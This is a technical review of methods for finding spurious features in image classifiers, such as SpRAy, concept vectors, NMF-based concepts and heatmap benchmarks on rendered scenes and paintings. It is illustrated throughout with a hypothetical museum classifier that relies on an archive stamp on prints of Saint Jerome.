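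SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's horse maps into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two both highlighted the tag, one in portrait-format photographs and the other in landscape-format ones, probably because the tag was in a different part of the map in each format. Stamps on prints of different shapes could be split in the same way, so more than one of the museum's groups may represent the same feature.

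SpRAy found a feature in the neural network's maps for "aeroplane" that the researchers had missed. This is a better example than the tag, which was not a blind test because the researchers had already found it by inspecting individual maps. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software filled in the borders of the others. For aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

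Nobody had listed the padding as a possible spurious feature, and it wasn't part of the original photographs. Scans of tall, narrow prints might need padding too. If prints of Jerome had different proportions from those of the other saints, a model could conceivably learn to identify him by the border, although this is an inference from the finding on photographs.

### Where the grouping breaks down

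Delzer and Bender show SpRAy working cleanly on Colored MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with added colours. They coloured half of the zeros red and left all the other digits white. SpRAy separated the zeros into those the model classified by colour and those it classified by shape. These pictures are non-photorealistic but far simpler than a print.

They then tried SpRAy on harder collections:

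| Collection | Type of picture | Task | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Simple computer-generated images | Is the small square dark or bright? | Background brightness |
| CelebA Smiling | Photographs with an added watermark | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of the watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Photographs | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Microscope images of tissue | Is there cancer? | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
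| Follicles | Microscope images of ovarian follicles | Is the follicle growing? | Size of the follicle |

For all but Follicles, Delzer and Bender built small training sets with very strong spurious correlations. In the symmetric version, each class had 500 pictures for training and validation, and only ten of these broke the correlation, such as ten smiling faces with a faint watermark. They used SpRAy to label each picture's value of the spurious feature, then tried several ways of repairing the models, once with SpRAy's labels and once with the true ones.

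Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy struggles with complex features and severe imbalance. Gender in CelebA Blond is a complex feature because a model could recognise it from beards, hairstyles, make-up or the shape of the chin. They explain that the resulting heatmaps don't fall into clear groups.

Imbalance may be a problem because the algorithm links each map to a fixed number, $k$, of its nearest neighbours. If $k$ is 20 and a class has ten exceptions, each exception can link to at most nine other exceptions. At least 11 of its links must go to ordinary pictures, which pulls the exceptions into the larger group. A smaller $k$ would avoid this, but someone searching for an unknown feature doesn't know how many exceptions there are. The museum's case is easier because 100 of its 500 Jeromes have no stamp.

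Overlapping features are another difficulty. The small square in Squares can appear anywhere, while the background surrounds it, so maps that reflect the same strategy could look quite different pixel by pixel. Delzer and Bender note that SpRAy can also use relevance scores from a deeper layer, where separate channels are more likely to respond to separate features. This could help with a print's overall paper tone, which covers the same area as the engraving, but people can't read those scores as pictures.

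CelebA Smiling also contains a real example of negative evidence, which Grad-CAM maps leave out. In one LRP map for "not smiling", the mouth counted in favour of the class and a bold watermark counted against it.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the most consistent repair method in the comparison, didn't need SpRAy's labels. It makes small, realistic changes to a picture until the model changes its answer. A teacher (a person or an unbiased model) then judges whether the true class has changed. In one example, making the watermark bolder changed the model's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", although the mouth stayed the same. The method can also expose a feature that nobody had named, but it requires an image generator that can produce believable pictures of the right kind, so one trained on faces would be of little use for engravings.

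### From a group of maps to a concept vector

Once SpRAy has found a group of heatmaps that highlight the same corner, the museum has a set of pictures that contain the unnamed feature. It can use these pictures, instead of examples collected in advance, to compute a concept activation vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents the feature.

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, used this idea to extend Reveal2Revise, a framework for finding and correcting spurious features. They favour a type of vector that Delzer and Bender write as

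$$v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[a, q]}{\sigma_q^2},$$

where $a$ is a picture's activations, $q$ is 1 if the picture has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of $q$. Because $q$ has only two values, $v$ is simply the average activations of pictures with the feature minus the average activations of those without it. Every picture $x$ then gets a score,

$$s(x) = v^\top a(x),$$

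and a person checks the pictures with the highest scores, corrects any wrong labels and recomputes the vector. A handful of examples can grow into a much larger set this way.

Suppose stamped Jeromes have average activations of (4, 1) and unstamped Jeromes have averages of (1, 1). The vector is (3, 0), so a new print with activations (3, 5) scores 9. To locate the feature in that print, one multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the vector, which gives (9, 0), and uses LRP to pass these amounts back to the pixels, producing a separate heatmap for the concept. The second channel was very active in this print, but it contributes nothing to the map because its average is the same for stamped and unstamped Jeromes.

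The comparison should stay within one class. In the museum's full collection, most of the stamped prints are Jeromes, while most of the unstamped ones show other subjects. A vector computed from all 1,000 prints would also pick up Jerome's lion and cardinal's hat. Comparing the 400 stamped Jeromes with the 100 unstamped ones largely avoids this.

A concept heatmap is calculated from the concept's score, so it shows where the feature is but not whether the "Jerome" score depends on it. Pahde and colleagues also describe a version that uses relevance scores for a chosen class instead of activations, which connects the result more closely to the prediction.

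They tested the framework on medical data, including photographs of skin lesions and chest X-rays, where it located rulers, plasters and pacemakers. A stamp on a print is also compact, so the method might work there, but this is an inference. They also distinguish such objects from artefacts with no particular location, such as a slight colour shift from one scanner. If the archive's scanner had made its Jeromes slightly yellower, a concept vector could still rank the prints by yellowness, but a heatmap would have no particular region to highlight.

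### Splitting activations into components

Grouping works less well when a picture contains several features. A print whose map highlights both the stamp and the lion doesn't fit neatly into either group. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) handles this by describing each piece of a picture as a sum of components.

CRAFT, a method from 2023, applies NMF to a classifier's activations. One collects the pictures that the model assigns to a class, cuts them into patches and runs each patch through the model up to a chosen layer. The activations form a table $A$ with one row per patch and one column per channel. The software then looks for two smaller tables, $U$ and $W$, that approximately reproduce it:

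$$(U, W) = \underset{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}{\arg\min}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - UW^\top\rVert_F^2$$

The expression on the right sums the squared errors over the whole table. Each column of $W$ is a concept, meaning a pattern of channel activity, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one patch. The user chooses the number of concepts, $r$.

Here is a small case with three patches, three channels and two concepts:

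$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&2\\0&3&0\\2&3&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&2\\0&3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The first patch contains only the first concept, the second patch contains only the second, and the third contains both. If the first patch showed a stamp and the second a lion, the factorisation would have separated them without any information about either. Since no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to each other, which tends to produce recognisable parts. To see what a concept represents, a person looks at the patches that contain the most of it. One can also calculate the amount at each position in a picture and show it as a heatmap.

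Pahde and colleagues point out that someone still has to inspect the concepts to find the one that represents the artefact, and that there may not be one, because NMF produces whichever concepts reproduce the activations most efficiently. A small stamp that affects few activations could be spread over several concepts or left in the reconstruction error. The Salient ImageNet project used single neurons as candidate features instead, but several neurons can respond to the same feature, and one neuron can respond to several unrelated things.

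### Ranking components with a gradient probe

NMF produces a list of concepts for each class but doesn't indicate which are spurious. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) ranks the concepts using the model's mistakes on held-out labelled images.

Suppose the model relies partly on the stamp to recognise Jerome. Its false negatives still show Jerome but were assigned to another class, probably because the stamp is missing. Its false positives are other saints that it labelled as Jerome, and the stamp is probably what misled it. If we could nudge the activations towards the correct answer, the stamp concept should appear in the false negatives and disappear from the false positives.

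The nudge is a single step along the gradient. If $\mathcal{L}$ measures how wrong the model's answer is, the new activations are

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a \mathcal{L},$$

where $d$ is the size of the step. The model's weights stay the same. After setting any negative activations to zero, the software recalculates the amount of each concept. It treats a concept as active if the amount is above zero. Let $E_{FN}$ be the share of false negatives in which the step activates the concept, minus the share in which it deactivates it. Let $E_{FP}$ be the share of false positives in which the step deactivates the concept, minus the share in which it activates it. The concept's score is their average:

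$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(E_{FN} + E_{FP}\right)$$

In a hypothetical case, "Jerome" has 20 false negatives and 20 false positives. The step activates the stamp concept in 15 of the false negatives and deactivates it in one, for a net 14 out of 20, or 0.70. It deactivates the concept in a net 12 of the 20 false positives, or 0.60. The score is 0.65, above the 0.55 threshold that Vitry and colleagues use to flag a concept as spurious.

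The researchers tested the method on three collections in which the spurious feature was known and matched the class in 95% of the training pictures. Colored MNIST pairs each digit with a colour. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with gender as the spurious feature for the class "blond". They then removed the flagged concepts from the activations and measured accuracy on the worst group, the combination of class and spurious feature on which the model is least accurate. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

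| | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged concepts per model | 4.9 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Correlation with the known feature, flagged concepts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Correlation with the known feature, other concepts | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Worst-group accuracy, original model | 31.2% | 45.9% | 43.4% |
| Worst-group accuracy, flagged concepts removed | 23.0% | 63.8% | 53.8% |
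| Worst-group accuracy, random concepts removed | 11.1% | 43.7% | 45.4% |

The Colored MNIST column shows results for a held-out set with the same correlation as the training data. The correlations are averages over the statistically significant pairs, ignoring sign.

The strongest result is on Waterbirds, where the flagged concepts mostly showed vegetation or open water, and removing them raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 percentage points. Methods that retrain a model using background labels reach a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% to 92.9%, but they use a larger network, and a museum searching for an unknown feature wouldn't have such labels.

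The CelebA results are harder to interpret. The flagged concepts correlated only slightly better with gender than the others did, and the result for removing random concepts varied so much (45.4 ± 17.9%) that it is a weak control. Several of the flagged concepts for "blond" and "not blond" showed hair. Vitry and colleagues suggest that these captured the hair's length and shape rather than its colour. This is plausible because hair length is correlated with gender in these photographs, but hair colour, the core feature, is in the same part of the image.

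The reasoning behind the score depends on false negatives still containing the evidence that belongs to the class, and they may not. A model could also miss a Jerome because the engraver left out the lion, and the nudge towards "Jerome" might then activate the lion concept. The lion would get a high score for the same reason as the stamp. A high score is therefore better evidence that the model depends on a concept than that the concept is spurious.

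On Colored MNIST, the method found the colours, but removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0%, and to 15.0% when the held-out set had no correlation between colour and digit. Vitry and colleagues suspect that colour and shape were entangled, so removing colour also damaged shape. In all ten runs, the method also failed to flag a concept for the digit nine, whose assigned colour was grey. The researchers suggest that the model treated grey as a default and didn't represent it strongly. If so, the method could also miss the plain paper or black ink of most prints.

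The researchers also trained models on a version of Colored MNIST with no spurious correlation. At the 0.55 threshold, the method still flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per model, depending on the held-out set. These concepts had almost no correlation with colour, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. These results weaken the researchers' conclusion that the method doesn't invent spurious features where there are none. None of the flagged concepts scored above 0.7, so a stricter threshold would have excluded them. However, the researchers chose 0.55 using collections whose spurious features they already knew, and a museum choosing a threshold for its own collection wouldn't have that information.

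The method doesn't need labels for the spurious feature, but it does need correct class labels and enough model mistakes. If a model missed three Jeromes and falsely identified two among 100 held-out prints, a single missed Jerome could change a concept's score by 0.17 and a single false one by 0.25. The mistakes also have to be informative, which requires unstamped Jeromes or stamped prints of other saints, and there would be few of these if the held-out prints came from the same archive. Prints from another library would supply more unstamped Jeromes, but the held-out set must contain some stamps, or NMF will have no stamp patches from which to form a concept.

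### Searching a transformer's concept circuits

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to automate deciding which concepts are spurious. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of a vision transformer's computation. The transcoder has a dictionary of 6,144 concepts, of which only about 35 are active at a time. Each concept has a heatmap showing how active it is in each patch of a picture.

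The transcoder's weights indicate how strongly one concept feeds into another in a later layer. Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by how often the two concepts are active together and call the resulting network a global concept circuit. To check that the connections matter, they replaced the ten most strongly connected concepts for each of 50 classes of ImageNet photographs with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, and the accuracy of a transformer trained on ImageNet fell from 70% to 44%. Both models scored 66% when the researchers replaced random concepts instead.

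To search for spurious features, the software finds the concept with the most influence on a class's score. It then labels each earlier concept that feeds strongly into that one as spurious if it is rarely active in pictures of the class, or causal if it is often active. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, this procedure linked graffiti to "freight car" and bird feeders to "hummingbird", matching earlier findings from the Spurious ImageNet project.

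Chen and colleagues describe this as discovery without human annotation, which is true only in the sense that nobody has to label graffiti or bird feeders. The search still uses pictures of each class from three collections that people had already labelled, and the researchers acknowledge that someone has to inspect a concept to interpret it. They present results for only two classes, so there is no estimate of how often the labels "spurious" and "causal" are wrong.

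The rule for choosing between those labels is a bigger problem. The stamp appears on 80% of the museum's Jeromes, so a stamp concept would often be active in pictures of that class, and the software would probably label it causal. It could also label a legitimate attribute spurious if the attribute appears in only a few prints. Chen and colleagues combine several collections so that the biases of any one matter less. The museum could do something similar if it found Jeromes in other archives to add.

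Chen and colleagues' experiment on removing spurious features is impressive, but it required someone to know beforehand that the background was the spurious feature. They identified the concepts to remove by comparing training pictures that were already sorted into land and water backgrounds. On Waterbirds, they raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. An earlier method, for which people picked out the background concepts by hand, reached 60% for waterbirds on land.

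They also write that, to their knowledge, their work is the first aimed at uncovering spurious correlations without domain knowledge. This claim seems too strong, because SpRAy found the aeroplane padding in 2019 without anyone suspecting it, although a person had to recognise what the group of maps showed.

### Naming the candidates

Once a museum has found a candidate feature, software can suggest names for it. Vitry and colleagues took the 100 patches that most strongly activated each flagged concept and gave them to NOVIC, a classifier that can choose from a very large vocabulary. In Waterbirds, the suggestions included "bamboo" and "damselfly" for land backgrounds, and "wave", "sea" and "blue whale" for open water.

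The background contained no whales, so the names are clues to be checked against the patches. Vitry and colleagues treat the names as a summary, not ground truth. The patches can be misleading too. One concept that seemed to represent coastlines often responded to the boundary between a bird and the sea. These results come from photographs, and a classifier of this kind may be less reliable on patches of an engraving, which might contain little more than parallel lines.

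Naming can also happen earlier in the process. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, present Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which reverses the order. A language model receives the name of a class and proposes 25 short descriptions, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for a cat. The software then draws a small red circle at different positions in each picture and uses CLIP to score how well each circled version matches each description. These scores form a fixed table $S$, which takes the place of $U$ in the factorisation:

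$$A \approx SW^\top$$

The software only has to find $W$, the pattern of activations that goes with each description. The advantage of this method is that its concepts are more consistent across images. In photographs of electric guitars, the concept "maple neck" highlighted the neck each time, while the leading concept from FACE, a related method that doesn't name its concepts, highlighted different parts of the guitar in different pictures.

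LAD can return only concepts on its word list, just as BEE could rank only what appeared in captions. The list can include surroundings as well as parts of the object, but it probably wouldn't include an archive stamp. If the classifier used the stamp, the factorisation might assign the stamp's activations to a concept with another name or leave them in the error.

Akash and colleagues argue that the words do more than label the concepts. In a test on 500 classes of ImageNet photographs, they let the software learn the first table freely, and a measure of how much the prediction depended on the top concepts fell from 0.902 to 0.507. But CRAFT and FACE, two methods that find concepts without words, scored 0.808 and 0.939 in the same comparison. The drop to 0.507 therefore reflects a particular way of running NMF and doesn't show that a search needs words to find the features a model uses.

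## Heatmaps on computer-rendered images

The searches for recurring features all end with a person deciding whether the heatmaps show something real. This is difficult with scanned prints because nobody knows beforehand what the collection contains, let alone what the model uses. It is easier with rendered images because whoever builds the scenes chooses which objects, colours and backgrounds accompany each label. The rendering software can also output an exact outline of every object.

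However, the scene description doesn't show what a model learned from the pictures. Some researchers therefore test heatmaps on renderings with a task in which only one region contains the answer, and assume that an accurate model uses that region. Others remove objects from the scene and measure how the model's output changes.

### Measuring how much of a map is in the right place

Two measures compare a heatmap with a region that should be highlighted. Both come from *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, and both need a map without negative values. If $R_p$ is the score of pixel $p$ and $G$ is the true region, relevance mass accuracy is the relevance inside the region divided by all the relevance in the image:

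$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

Relevance rank accuracy ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. If the true region has $K$ pixels, one takes the $K$ highest-scoring pixels in the image, a set called $P_K$, and calculates the share that lies inside the region:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{K}$$

Suppose the true region has four pixels, with relevance scores of 24, 3, 2 and 1, and only two pixels outside it have nonzero scores, 6 and 4. The region contains 30 of the total relevance of 40, so the mass accuracy is 0.75. The four highest scores are 24, 6, 4 and 3, and only two of those pixels are inside the region, so the rank accuracy is 0.5. The mass accuracy is higher because one pixel inside the region accounts for most of the total relevance.

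Neither number means much without the size of the region. A map with the same score everywhere has a mass accuracy equal to the region's share of the image. A mass accuracy of 0.3 would therefore be poor for an object that fills a third of the picture but good for a small stamp.

### CLEVR-XAI

CLEVR is a program that renders cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey floor and writes questions about them. Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek used it in 2020 to build CLEVR-XAI, a test set of 10,000 images with three to ten objects each. Its 39,761 simple questions are each about one object, such as what the small cyan sphere is made of. To get each object's outline, they rendered every scene a second time with the lights off and a different flat colour for each object.

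They trained a question-answering network on ordinary CLEVR images and computed heatmaps for the 98.2% of simple questions it answered correctly. The last row of the table gives approximate values for a map with no information, calculated from the published outline sizes.

| Method | Mass, target object | Rank, target object | Mass, large targets only | Mass, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
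| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Input gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| No information | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.16 |

LRP did very well, given that the average target covers less than 3% of the image. Grad-CAM did better than chance but put only 9% of its relevance on the target.

The researchers attribute Grad-CAM's poor result to its averaging of the gradients over the whole image. The network's low resolution probably contributes too. For an image of 128 × 128 pixels, its last convolutional layer works out to 7 × 7 cells. Each cell therefore covers about 330 pixels, while the average small object covers 189, so the map is too coarse to outline such an object. Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55 when the researchers kept only large targets, which fits this explanation. A model with a finer last layer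 might give a better result.

The researchers' way of combining the red, green and blue values also helped the other methods. They tried ten ways and reported the best one for each method. For mass accuracy, the best was usually to square the values and add them, which gives bright pixels more weight. Squaring the scores in the example above would raise the mass accuracy from 0.75 to 0.92 without changing where the map is brightest. Grad-CAM has only one value per position, so the researchers did not combine values for it.

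They also tuned other settings on the test set. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients had a mass accuracy of only 0.27. The 0.71 in the table comes from a baseline filled with the average colour of the training images, which is close to the grey of the floor. A floor that matches the baseline gets almost no credit, just as black ink gets none under a black baseline. This works well in a test where the floor is irrelevant, but a museum that used blank paper as its baseline would have trouble detecting that a model relied on the colour of the paper.

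The scores therefore reflect the methods at their best, with settings that could not have been chosen without the right answers. LRP's results also depended on its settings, and using the ε rule in every layer gave very poor results.

The outlines are a less reliable standard for judging a heatmap when the model makes a mistake. When asked for the colour of a yellow ball, the network answered "brown", and the LRP map highlighted a small brown cylinder. The map's mass accuracy was 0.0, although it had probably located what the network used. For this reason, the researchers scored only correct answers. Someone looking for spurious features is especially interested in cases like this, where the model used the wrong thing.

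### FunnyBirds

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tested what the model used by removing things from the scene. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Cartoon-style shading makes the pictures look more like illustrations than the CLEVR scenes do.

For each test image, the researchers removed one part of the bird at a time and measured how far the score for the correct species fell. They also removed random parts from half of the training images, so that the model was trained on birds with missing parts and the test avoided occlusion's problem with unfamiliar images.

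They then ranked the parts by measured importance and by heatmap score, and compared the two rankings. The agreement score runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no relationship on average. They also checked how often a map highlighted something unimportant, meaning a body part or background object whose removal lowered the score by less than 5%. They tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method. The table shows three of the methods on three standard classifiers and lists the second measure as a false alarm rate.

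| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Agreement, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Agreement, gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| False alarms, Grad-CAM | 13% | 26% | 9% |
| False alarms, Integrated Gradients | 3% | 19% | 10% |
| False alarms, gradient × input | 6% | 46% | 57% |

Grad-CAM, the worst method in the CLEVR-XAI table, has the best agreement here on two of the three classifiers. The false alarm rate of gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, rises from 6% to 57% when the classifier changes. Choosing a method for engravings from either ranking would be unwise without testing it on the museum's own model.

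None of the 24 combinations scored above 0.79 for agreement. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods usually find important areas but don't reliably show which area matters most. If this holds for prints, a stamp that looks brighter than the lion on the heatmap may still affect the answer less.

Removing parts one at a time may cause some of the false alarms. If a model can recognise a species from either its wings or its tail, removing only one may change little, and both would count as unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of agreement assumes the parts act separately.

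FunnyBirds also contains no spurious feature. The researchers confirmed that a classifier couldn't identify the species from the background alone, and most of the models ignored background objects almost completely. The simple questions in CLEVR-XAI have the same limitation. Both tests measure whether heatmaps find core features, so any conclusion about spurious ones is an inference.

### CLEVR-Hans, where the fault is a colour

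CLEVR-Hans does contain spurious features. In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020) used the CLEVR renderer to create a version with three classes. A scene belongs to the first class if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training and validation images, but its colour is random in the test images. In the second class, a small sphere is always metal in the training and validation images, but not always in the test images. The third class has no spurious feature.

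A standard convolutional network was right on 99.55% of the validation images but only 70.34% of the test images. The grey cube caused most of the difficulty, and the metal sphere seemed to cause little.

A heatmap can't separate the cube from its grey color, because both are in the same place. If the map highlights the cube, a person checking it would probably approve, because the cube does define the class. The network's original Grad-CAM maps were too vague to show even which objects mattered.

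The researchers then tried to fix the network by retraining it with a penalty for Grad-CAM maps that differed from supplied outlines of the relevant objects. The new maps clearly highlighted those objects, but test accuracy rose only from 70.34% to 70.77%, and the network still made nearly all of the same mistakes.

The same repair helped more in a seven-class version, where test accuracy rose from 84.50% to 89.26%. The errors there were presumably due in part to the network relying on the wrong parts of the images. Even after the repair, test accuracy remained well below the network's 96% accuracy on the validation images.

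The museum could have a similar problem if a colourist had tinted the lion yellow in every picture of Jerome from the archive. A model might learn to detect a yellow animal, and its heatmaps would highlight the lion. The museum would conclude from this that the model had learned the right attribute, until the model failed on an uncoloured print.

Stammer and colleagues solved the problem with a different kind of model. The first part converts the scene into a table that lists each object's shape, size, material and colour, and the second part classifies the table. Integrated Gradients can then score the entry "grey" separately from the entry "cube". After the researchers added a rule that grey should never count, test accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.5%, though this figure varied considerably between runs. Accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%.

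This method needs a vocabulary of features chosen in advance. The table has a column for colour because someone decided that colour might matter, and the researchers trained the first part on scenes with labelled attributes. A feature without a column, such as the direction of the hatching in an engraving, could not appear in the explanation. Splitting the activations into components needs no such vocabulary, but the gradient probe's results on Colored MNIST suggest that it doesn't always separate colour from shape.

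### Backgrounds behind traffic signs

In CLEVR-Hans, the spurious feature is part of the object. A background is easier to separate from the object on a heatmap, and people often treat a highlighted background as a sign of a faulty model. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on rendered German traffic signs.

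They made six datasets, each with 82 kinds of sign, 41,000 training images and 49,200 test images. In three, each sign appears in its likely surroundings, so a wildlife warning has a natural background and a sign warning of children has an urban one. In the other three, the background is random. In each group of three, one dataset has the camera facing the sign directly, one varies the camera angle by a medium amount, and one varies it by a large amount.

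The researchers trained three classifiers on each dataset and computed heatmaps with Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP hides many combinations of image blocks, runs the model on each and estimates how much each block contributed. The researchers scored the heatmaps by pixel ratio, which is essentially relevance mass accuracy for the positive scores, with the sign as the true region. A lower ratio means more relevance on the background. The table shows the results for the datasets with a direct camera view.

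| Classifier and method | Trained with random backgrounds | Trained with matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small, Kernel SHAP | 0.659 | 0.633 |
| ConvNeXt-Small, Grad-CAM | 0.547 | 0.587 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, Kernel SHAP | 0.637 | 0.619 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.815 | 0.687 |
| ResNet-50, Kernel SHAP | 0.742 | 0.731 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.919 | 0.904 |

Training with matching backgrounds moved relevance towards the background in 15 of the 18 comparisons across all camera settings. Each comparison used 16,400 test images, enough to detect even small shifts, but most of the differences are far too small for a person to notice on individual maps. For ConvNeXt-Small, training with matching backgrounds increased the background's relevance under Kernel SHAP but decreased it under Grad-CAM.

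For the classifiers in the left-hand column, the surroundings gave no clue to the sign, yet Kernel SHAP still put between a quarter and just over a third of its positive relevance outside the sign. Someone who saw only these maps might wrongly suspect a spurious background. Comparison with a second model trained without the correlation revealed the correlation's effect. A museum could train such a model only if it already knew which correlation to remove.

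Sielemann and colleagues suggest that some of this background relevance is legitimate, because a model has to detect the edge of a sign against its surroundings to recognise the shape. To test this, they trained classifiers on signs of a single shape, which can't be told apart by outline. The Kernel SHAP ratio rose by 0.03 to 0.08, more than it changed with the background correlation. This supports their explanation, but the single-shape classifiers also had to distinguish only 25 kinds of sign instead of 82, which may account for part of the rise. Varying the camera angle had no clear effect.

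The classifiers used the backgrounds, but only very slightly. Those trained with matching backgrounds consistently did better on test images with matching backgrounds, and in most cases did worst on those with random backgrounds. ConvNeXt-Small, trained with matching backgrounds and a direct view, scored 99.89% on matching test images and 99.80% on those with random backgrounds. The signs are so easy to recognise that the backgrounds add very little. The study therefore shows how heatmaps respond to slight reliance on the background, and the difference might be much clearer for a model that relied on it heavily.

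### What carries over to artworks

The plain backgrounds in CLEVR-XAI probably make the methods look better than they are. A grey floor has almost nothing for a map to highlight by mistake, whereas an engraver may fill the whole sheet with lines, using the same hatching for the saint, the rocks and the sky. Hesse and colleagues report that they also tried real photographs as backgrounds and textured body parts, and that this hardly changed their results because the models learned to ignore the additions. This is somewhat reassuring, but only for backgrounds that don't predict the class.

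Each scene also contains only a few separate objects with sharp boundaries. The mass and rank measures require an outline of the feature, so they don't work for brushwork or overall tone. Even for a stamp, someone would have to decide whether the paper between its lines belongs to the region.

In all four experiments, the researchers trained the models on thousands of renderings from the same generator that produced the test images, and the models were nearly always right on images like those in training. In CLEVR-XAI, LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for answers in which the network was almost completely confident. A model trained on 1,000 prints would probably be less confident, and its maps could be more diffuse.

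The traffic signs are the most realistic of these renderings. *Synset Signset Germany* (Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues, 2025) checked the rendering pipeline against photographs of real German signs, and the pipeline includes dirt, wear and physically correct lighting. This realism makes the results more relevant to photographs, but not to engravings. The cartoon-like FunnyBirds look more like some illustrations, though they lack the marks left by paper, ink or scanning.

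Like most controlled tests, the tests on rendered images are limited because the researchers knew where to look. They measured how much relevance fell inside an outline they already had, which is easier than noticing an unexpected feature among hundreds of heatmaps. A person using a method with a mass accuracy of 0.85 on the correct object might still be unable to say what is wrong with the model.

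The negative results seem more likely than the scores to apply to artistic images. The problem with the grey cube would be the same in a painting. If heatmaps of simple scenes assign a good deal of relevance to backgrounds that predict nothing, a highlighted margin on a print is weak evidence of a fault. The rankings of methods are much less likely to hold, since they already changed from one set of renderings to another.

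## Heatmaps on paintings, prints and sketches

A painting has no scene file, so researchers who test heatmaps on art usually compare them with boxes people have drawn around objects. Christian art suits this approach because painters identified saints by a fairly fixed set of attributes. No published study appears to have added a spurious feature to a collection of artworks and checked whether heatmaps revealed it, so the evidence from art is indirect.

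### A classifier trained on saints

Milani and Fraternali (2020), in *A Data Set and a Convolutional Model for Iconography Classification in Paintings*, built ArtDL, a dataset of 42,479 images of artworks labelled with ten Christian saints, including Jerome. They retrained most layers of a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet photographs, on 14,912 paintings. On the test set, the model correctly identified 92 of the 118 paintings of Jerome and wrongly labelled 38 other paintings as him.

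The class activation maps mostly highlighted the features an art historian would hope to see. For Mary Magdalene, the strongest region was her ointment jar, followed by her hair. For Jerome, the maps highlighted his face, beard and lion in some paintings and his red cardinal's hat in others. The map for Saint Sebastian highlighted the arrows but not his naked torso, a feature he shares with Christ in many scenes. For the Virgin Mary, the map covered her veiled head and the Christ Child.

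The maps also helped to explain an apparent mistake. One painting of Mary between Jerome and Peter was labelled only "Peter", but the network gave Jerome a probability of over 90%. The map highlighted the lion at Jerome's feet, so the network had correctly identified a saint whom the label left out.

Milani and Fraternali conclude that the network uses the same clues as people do. Their examples fit this, but they are a small selection, and the researchers didn't cover the lion or the jar to see whether the network's answer changed. The network could also have used other clues. About 40% of the images are black and white. Most sources supplied only colour images, but the Italian national catalogue, which supplied almost half of the images originally collected, published almost only black-and-white ones. If some saints were more common in that catalogue, the lack of colour would help to predict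 them. The researchers also padded every image to a square, the same step that gave the aeroplane classifier its spurious blue border.

### How well the maps cover the attributes

Pinciroli Vago, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing CAM Algorithms for the Identification of Salient Image Features*, measured how well maps from the same classifier matched 2,957 boxes they had drawn around attributes in 823 ArtDL paintings. They made the maps with CAM, Grad-CAM and two Grad-CAM variants. Grad-CAM++ weights the gradient at each position separately, which is meant to cover objects more completely. Smooth Grad-CAM++ averages the Grad-CAM++ maps of several copies of the picture with random noise added.

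Their main measure is intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area shared by two regions by the total area they cover:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 when the regions coincide and 0 when they don't touch.

The best method depended on what counted as the right region. Smooth Grad-CAM++ matched individual attributes best because it produces small, separate regions. With the same settings, it did worst when the researchers compared the whole map with all the boxes at once. Grad-CAM, which highlights larger connected areas, did best on that comparison.

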